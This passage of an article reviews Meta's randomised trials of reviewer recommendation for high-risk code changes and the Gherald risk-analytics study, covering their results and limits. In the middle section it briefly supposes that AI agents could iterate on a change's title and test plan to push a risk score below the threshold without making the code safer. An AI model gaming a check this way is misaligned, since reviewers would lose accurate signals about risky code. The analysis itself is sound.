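### Meta's experiments with extra reviewers

In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested this workflow in a randomised experiment. Over five weeks, they randomly split 15,794 changes with risk scores in the top 5%, excluding configuration changes. Half went through normal review, and the other half got an extra reviewer chosen by a recommendation program. If the author tried to land one of these changes without resolving the warning, they saw a message that they could dismiss by giving a reason.

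| Outcome | Difference with the workflow |
|---|---|
| Changes abandoned | 13.1% more |
| Final version below the high-risk threshold | 9.6% more |
| Comments | 6.2% more |
| Versions of each change | 4.9% more |
| Time reviewers spent reading | 1.0% more |
| Time from first version to landing | 0.5% more |

Rejections didn't change significantly, so authors seem to have withdrawn or revised risky work on their own after the warning or the comments. Because the researchers assigned changes at random, the workflow very probably caused these differences.

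Whether it prevented incidents is unclear, because the experiment didn't measure them. In the 2023 test, about one in 113 of the riskiest 5% of changes caused an incident. At that rate, each half of the experiment would have included about 70 changes that caused incidents, and a reduction of less than about 30% could easily have looked like chance.

It is also unclear how far the lower final scores reflect safer code. The message gave authors a reason to lower the score, and the model behind it uses a change's title and test plan as well as its code, so some authors may have improved only the description. The problem would be worse with agents, which can try dozens of versions in the time a person takes to write one.

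The small rise in reading time is surprising because every change in the test group got an extra reviewer. Some of those reviewers may have barely looked at the changes, and engineers complained that the program often chose people who didn't know the code.

Paraspatki and colleagues therefore built a new recommender that favours people with recent, substantial involvement in the files and in the author's work. They compared it with the old one in a two-week trial on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. Recommended reviewers commented 9.9% more and accepted 7.8% more changes, and total reading time rose 10.8%. The share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold didn't differ significantly. Better-matched reviewers evidently participated more, but this trial gives no direct evidence that the code became safer.

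The new recommender would need adjusting for changes written by agents. The largest part of its training target, 35%, measures how much attention a candidate has paid to the author's earlier changes. When the author is an agent with thousands of changes, that might favour whoever skims the most of them. Experience with the files, which counts for 25%, would be a better guide.

### Does showing reviewers the risk help them find faults?

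A smaller experiment did measure whether reviewers found faults. Yu, Cogo and colleagues, in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, built a tool called Gherald that shows reviewers the record behind a change. It displays the author's experience and the past changes and bugs in each edited file and function. It scores a file like this:

file risk = log(c + 2) × (b + 1) ÷ (c − b + 1)

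Here c is the number of recent changes to the file and b is the number of recent bugs, with older changes and bugs counting for less. A file with nine recent changes and four bugs scores about eight times as high as one with nine changes and no bugs.

Each participant received three small changes from a Java library, ranked them by risk and then looked for faults. The final analysis included 48 people:

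| Measure | With Gherald (26 people) | Without (22 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the correct ranking | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Average share of known faults found | 30% | 12% |
| People who found at least one known fault | 13 | 5 |
| Known faults found per hour | 1.38 | 0.71 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the difference in speed narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0503). Gherald doesn't point to faulty lines, so its users may have found more faults because they knew which changes deserved a closer look.

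These results probably overstate what a risk score would do in practice. Yu and colleagues chose changes for which Gherald's scores matched the known faults, so they tested an unusually accurate warning. The participants had never worked on the library, while an experienced maintainer may already know which files cause trouble. The sample was also less than half the planned 106.

A real gate is wrong far more often, so reviewers might ignore its warnings. Telling them why it flagged a change should help, because "this file has caused four incidents" is useful to know even when the change is harmless.
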